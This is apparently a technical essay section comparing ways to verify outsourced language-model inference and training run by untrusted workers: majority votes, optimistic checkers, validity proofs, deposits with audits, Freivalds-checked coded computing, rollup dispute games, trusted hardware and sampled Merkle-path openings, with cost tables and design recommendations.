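A majority vote among N workers costs N units. If the client draws workers independently and the adversarial ones agree on a false answer, the vote fails with probability

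Σ C(N, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(N−i), summed over all i > N/2.

The smallest N that brings the vote's chance of failure below one in a million is 23 at p = 0.1, 131 at p = 0.3 and 553 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.5, the vote fails half the time for every odd N. Above p = 0.5, adding workers makes failure more likely. At p = 0.6, for example, a single worker is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

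Under optimistic verification, a wrong answer stands only if all k checkers are adversarial, which has probability pᵏ. Reducing this probability to one in a million takes 20 checkers at p = 0.5 and 132 at p = 0.9. The same formula gives the number of workers to hire under Verde.

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
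| Majority vote | 23 | 131 | 553 | impossible | impossible | 2 s | 2 s |
| Hired workers, dispute if they differ | 6 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 132 | 2 s | 2 s if all agree, otherwise after the dispute |
| One worker and k checkers | 7 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 133 | 2 s | when the challenge window closes (minutes to a week) |
| Validity proof | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 2 s | just over 2 minutes, but about half an hour at p = 0.9 |

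The half hour in the last row is the average time lost to workers that refuse to deliver a proof. The second row assumes that honest workers get identical results without slowing down, as they would with Sable's integer model. The table omits Lagrange codes because a language model is not a low-degree polynomial, and the game of coding because two texts have no midpoint.

A proof takes less computation than a majority vote once p reaches about 0.2, where the vote needs 51 workers. It takes less computation than checkers once p reaches about 0.76, where 50 checkers are needed to reduce the risk to one in a million.

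The second crossover depends on the assumptions. It falls to 0.71 if a proof takes 42 units, and rises to 0.86 if the baseline is SGLang, the faster server, where the overhead is about 90. A client that accepts a risk of one in a thousand should prefer checkers up to p = 0.87.

If the model generates 1,000 of the 4,096 tokens, the proof adds only two to three units. Reply length matters less than this suggests, because a checker that has the whole reply can pass it through the model at once. Solberg measured 1.30 seconds for a prompt of about this length, so the GPU time for one proof would cover 71 checks, and the crossover would be at about p = 0.82.

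In an open network, the attacker can raise p by adding fake identities. With 100 honest machines, p is 0.9 if the attacker adds 900 and 0.99 if the attacker adds 9,900. At 0.99, the client would need 1,375 checkers, which would cost about $1.78 per reply, while a proof would still cost 6.4 cents.

### What deposits and audits change

The table assumes independent draws, checkers that always recompute the answer, and no deposits. The assumption that checkers always recompute is the weakest. In the earlier game between a worker and a watcher, the watcher checked only 9.1% of jobs. If honest checkers check that rarely and p is 0.5, 20 checkers let a wrong answer through 39% of the time.

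Deposits can make the job far cheaper if the workers only want money. With the random 1% audits of Chan and colleagues, the job costs 1.5 units on average at Sable's price, whatever p is, but the worker must deposit more than 99 times what it could gain from a wrong answer.

Locking up that $66 deposit for a week costs 6.4 cents at 5% annual interest, about as much as the client saves by not proving every job. The deposit deters a worker from cheating only if a wrong answer is worth at most 67 cents to the worker. If each job needs its own week-long deposit, proving every job is cheaper once a wrong answer is worth more than that. If the deposit is locked for only ten minutes, the threshold rises to about $675.

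These limits apply only to rational workers. A vandal would still get a false answer past a 1% audit 99 times out of 100.

### Checking each result before decoding

An error-correcting code needs two extra workers for every adversarial worker, but one is enough if the client can detect wrong results another way. *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing* (Tang, Gangwani and colleagues, 2021) uses Freivalds' check to detect them.

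Suppose a worker holds a coded block X and has to multiply it by a new vector b in every round of training. Before the first round, the client picks a secret random vector r and computes the key s = rX. When the worker returns y, the client tests whether r·y = s·b. Here is an example modulo 7:

- X = [1 2; 3 4] and r = (2, 3), so s = (11, 16) = (4, 2).
- For b = (1, 1), the correct result is y = (3, 7) = (3, 0). Both r·y and s·b equal 6, so the client accepts.
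- If the worker sends (3, 1) instead, r·y is 9, or 2 modulo 7, and the client rejects.

The client computes s only once because X stays the same. It can check each result on arrival, whereas a Lagrange decoder has to wait for every worker except the expected stragglers.

With K blocks, a function of degree d, S stragglers and A adversarial workers, the requirement drops from (K − 1)d + S + 2A + 1 workers to

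N ≥ (K − 1)d + S + A + 1.

For a quadratic function on 100 blocks with ten adversaries, this saves only ten workers out of 219. The saving is much larger if 40% of workers are adversarial, when the client needs about 332 workers, roughly the same as with list decoding, instead of 995. The scheme also works when most workers are adversarial, since 199 honest workers are enough however many others return wrong results. With only 100 honest workers, the client could process 50 blocks at a time.

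Tang and colleagues tested the scheme on logistic regression with 12 small machines as workers and a dataset of 6,000 examples with 5,000 features each. They split the data into nine blocks, so a worker's product takes about 3.3 million multiplications and the client's check takes fewer than 6,000. They used a prime just below 2²⁵, so a wrong result has at most a one-in-33-million chance of passing the check.

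With 12 workers and nine blocks, the Lagrange code can tolerate one straggler and one adversarial worker. The checked version can tolerate any three faulty workers, such as one straggler and two adversarial workers. It trained up to 4.2 times as fast as the Lagrange code and up to 7.6 times as fast as a version without coding. The adversarial workers either flipped the signs of their results or sent the same vector every time, so the test didn't include subtle attacks. The check would catch those with the same probability, because its chance of detecting an error doesn't depend on the error's size.

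The client can also change the code during training. When it catches a worker lying, it drops that worker and can switch from 12 workers and nine blocks to 11 workers and eight blocks. Each remaining worker then does more work, but the client can still finish without three of the results. Tang and colleagues prepare the encoded data and keys for these settings in advance, because re-encoding during the run would be slow.

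The design adds two assumptions. The keys must stay secret from the workers, and the job must have a check that takes much less work than the job itself. Matrix products have such a check, but the client still has to compute the nonlinear steps. In logistic regression, the client computes one sigmoid per example between two rounds of multiplication. In the running example, more than 10 gigabytes of activations would have to be sent back and forth, so the scheme suits a client on a fast internal network much better than a client at home.

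### Proving an answer only if someone disputes it

A worker can also postpone the proof until someone challenges the answer. Optimism's *ZK Dispute Game*, a specification for rollups, works as follows:

1. A proposer posts a claim with a deposit.
2. Anyone can challenge it with a deposit of their own before the challenge window closes. If nobody does, the claim stands.
3. After a challenge, anyone may submit a validity proof of the claim within a second time limit. If a valid proof arrives, the proposer wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

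The challenger sends one message instead of dozens and doesn't have to prove anything. For the $10,000 reply with a one-day window, this lowers the budget for getting past censorship from $65.70 under the plain 47-message bisection to $1.39. An undisputed job costs one unit plus whatever the watchers spend. A dispute adds about 50 units, so the challenger's deposit should be more than 6.4 cents to make groundless challenges unprofitable.

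Optimism's version, described in *ZK Fault Proof VM*, proves the whole disputed range at once. In Kailua, another rollup system, the proposer also publishes commitments to intermediate states. According to Boundless' *Design Overview*, a proof then has to cover only the stretch between two of them. If a worker in the running example published a commitment for each of the 64 layers, a dispute would concern a single layer. Based on Solberg's timings, proving a layer would take about 1.6 seconds of GPU time, excluding the parts of a proof that all layers share.

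Succinct, which makes the proof software that Optimism's design initially uses, advertises the savings in a comparison for rollup operators. Succinct lists finality as seven days with interactive disputes, one or seven days with proofs on demand, and an hour or less if the operator proves everything. It says disputes lock up thousands of ether in the worst interactive case, compared with 5 to 15 with proofs on demand.

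Teixeira disputes the one-day figure in *Best of Both Worlds?*. Attackers who can keep messages off the chain for a week can block one challenge as easily as several, so a design with fewer messages must still allow a week for challenges. Teixeira helped develop Dave, a competing interactive protocol, but the argument holds for any system with a deadline and is consistent with L2BEAT's reasoning about hostile validators.

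Teixeira also objects to how much work the defender must do. On BOB, a rollup that uses Kailua, each batch covers 12 hours of transactions, divided into 3,600 slices. An attacker can post 3,600 false claims, each wrong in a different slice, and force the defender to prove every slice. If the defender had only a hundredth of the necessary hardware, the chain would slow to a hundredth of its speed. In Dave, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers.

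A single machine learning job has one right answer, so one proof settles every conflicting claim about it. But a worker with many open jobs can still face more challenges than it can answer. Proving a reply takes 50 times as long as computing it, so if one GPU computes replies and a second proves them, an attacker can overwhelm the second by challenging more than 2% of the replies. The worker can use the attackers' deposits to rent more GPUs if it gets the money, or credit, before the proofs are due.

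The deadline for proofs creates a risk that an ordinary validity proof doesn't have. If an attacker keeps the proof off the chain until time runs out, a correct answer loses. Optimism assumes that a prover can finish in time and that every valid claim has a proof. Sable doesn't fully meet the second assumption, because its integer model is undefined for some inputs. A contract also couldn't check Sable's proofs until recursion makes them smaller, so for now the judge would have to be an ordinary computer.

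Proofs on demand shorten a dispute, but someone still has to notice the wrong answer and challenge it in time, so these proofs do not address the verifier's dilemma.

### Trusted hardware for a quick first answer

Chan and colleagues' Optimistic TEE-Rollups let a client rely on an answer before the challenge window closes. The worker runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of hardware Base uses for its attestations. A TEE is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. It signs hashes of the request and reply, along with a fingerprint of the program that ran.

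The client checks the signature and treats the answer as provisionally final. Chan and colleagues put the time to reach this point at about 500 milliseconds, but the running example alone takes 1.86 seconds, or a little over two seconds with the 15% to 20% they allow for encryption. The answer becomes fully final when the challenge window closes or a random audit produces a valid proof. If 1% of jobs are audited, the client pays for about 1.7 units.

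This design also assumes that the manufacturer is honest and that nobody has broken the chip. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware using side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign false answers, and the system is then no safer than ordinary optimistic verification. The signature also identifies only the program, so the program has to check a hash of the weights it loads.

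Chan and colleagues also let the client encrypt a confidential prompt so that only the protected hardware can read it, but watchers then can't rerun the prompt. If the hardware fails, the audits have to catch most of the fraud.

The published performance figures come from simulated GPUs. Chan and colleagues report an average delay of 0.8 seconds with 1% of jobs audited, and say that proving a job takes more than 1,200 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Audits would then add more than 12 seconds to the average under their own formula, so they must have assumed faster proofs or fewer audits to get 0.8 seconds. Audits would add about 0.9 seconds if each proof took 92.5 seconds, as with Sable. Chan and colleagues also estimate that having a contract check a proof costs $45 and that a request under their own scheme costs seven cents.

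Base's one-day withdrawals rely on a related combination of attestations and validity proofs. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that this system was running on the main network by 21 May 2026. Either an attestation or a validity proof can finalise a result on its own, and a validity proof can override an attestation. Base produces the attestations in a protected hardware environment in Amazon's cloud, so users also have to trust Amazon for results without a validity proof.

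### Opening random samples of the computation

The 50 units that a proof adds come from proving every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the worker commit to every step but reveal only a few. The worker builds a Merkle tree over the activations of the whole run and sends the root with its answer. The client then draws a random path through the network:

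1. It picks a random output neuron and asks for its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
2. It checks these against the two commitments, one to the run and one to the model, and recomputes the neuron's value.
3. It picks one of the neurons that fed into it at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

The path matters because two similar models differ mostly in their later layers. In an early design, the client checked a single neuron anywhere in the network, and a substitute model often passed.

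For Llama-2-7B on a gaming GPU, committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of data per path. The worker therefore does barely more than one unit of computation. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to make a proof on the same machine.

In exchange, the client relies on a statistical assumption called trace separation, which holds that two models that give clearly different answers also have clearly different activations. The experiments support it for one pair of closely related models, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. When Anchuri and colleagues inserted one model's activations into the other, they no longer fitted the weights, and the mismatch grew from about 0.01 in the first block to 0.27 in the last. They also tried to forge activations that would fit, using gradient descent, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

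The method is much weaker against a worker that runs the right model but changes one number during the computation. A random path has at most a 1/N chance of passing through a particular neuron in a layer of N neurons. In a layer with 5,120 neurons, the client would need about 23,600 paths to catch the change 99% of the time. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would take up about 80 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem, along with a version in which the client doesn't have to choose the path itself.

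Randomness takes less computation to obtain if the worker can't read the prompt. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, the client hides three extra tokens in the encrypted prompt and compares the model's output for them with a precomputed table. On the paper's distance measure, honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9, while one extra training step changed the output by at least 471. But a worker that skips half of the tokens at random still passes one time in eight, and private computation is slow. The fastest version was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, but Sable's proofs have since eliminated that advantage.

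### Choosing a design

In a private cluster, the operator knows every machine, and p may be very small. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised and failures are independent, two workers will return the same wrong answer in at most one job in a million. Running the job on both takes two units. Checked coding is better when the job consists of large matrix products and slow machines cause most of the delay. Neither method helps if a flaw in shared software gives an attacker all the workers, since the attacker could also control the machine that holds the keys.

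A marketplace of strangers that handles many cheap requests can't know p, and 51 units per reply is too much for it. Deposits with random audits take about 1.5 units and suit workers whose only motive is to save on computation. Sampled openings add almost nothing to that total and should quickly expose a worker that routinely serves a smaller model. Trusted hardware is useful if clients want to act on a reply within seconds. All of these methods can miss a single altered reply, so the marketplace should limit how much money can depend on any one reply.

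For a single answer that releases $10,000, the client should ask for a proof. It adds only 6.4 cents, and fake identities cannot weaken its guarantee. Audits at a 1% rate would require a deposit of almost a million dollars, and a random path would probably miss a change to one token. The client should still have several possible provers and avoid an early deadline, because the remaining risk is that no proof arrives. If the payer is a smart contract, it has to wait for smaller proofs or accept a dispute system with a window of days.

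A long training run is still too large to prove. Anchuri and colleagues point out that training happens rarely and can tolerate slow proofs, but at Kaizen's speed, proving the training of even a small image network would take months. Optimistic methods are also harder to use for training than for inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that both the computation and the input data are far larger. Volunteers are unlikely to spend thousands of dollars repeating a run on the chance of finding fraud.

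Hiring two workers and settling their disagreements with Verde is the most practical choice. RepOps adds 67% overhead for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, so two workers do the equivalent of about 3.3 ordinary runs. Drawing workers at random would be impractical, since reducing the risk to one in a million at p = 0.5 takes 20 complete runs. It is better for the client to choose two unconnected operators that it has reason to trust. If each has a 1% chance of cheating, both cheat in one run out of 10,000.
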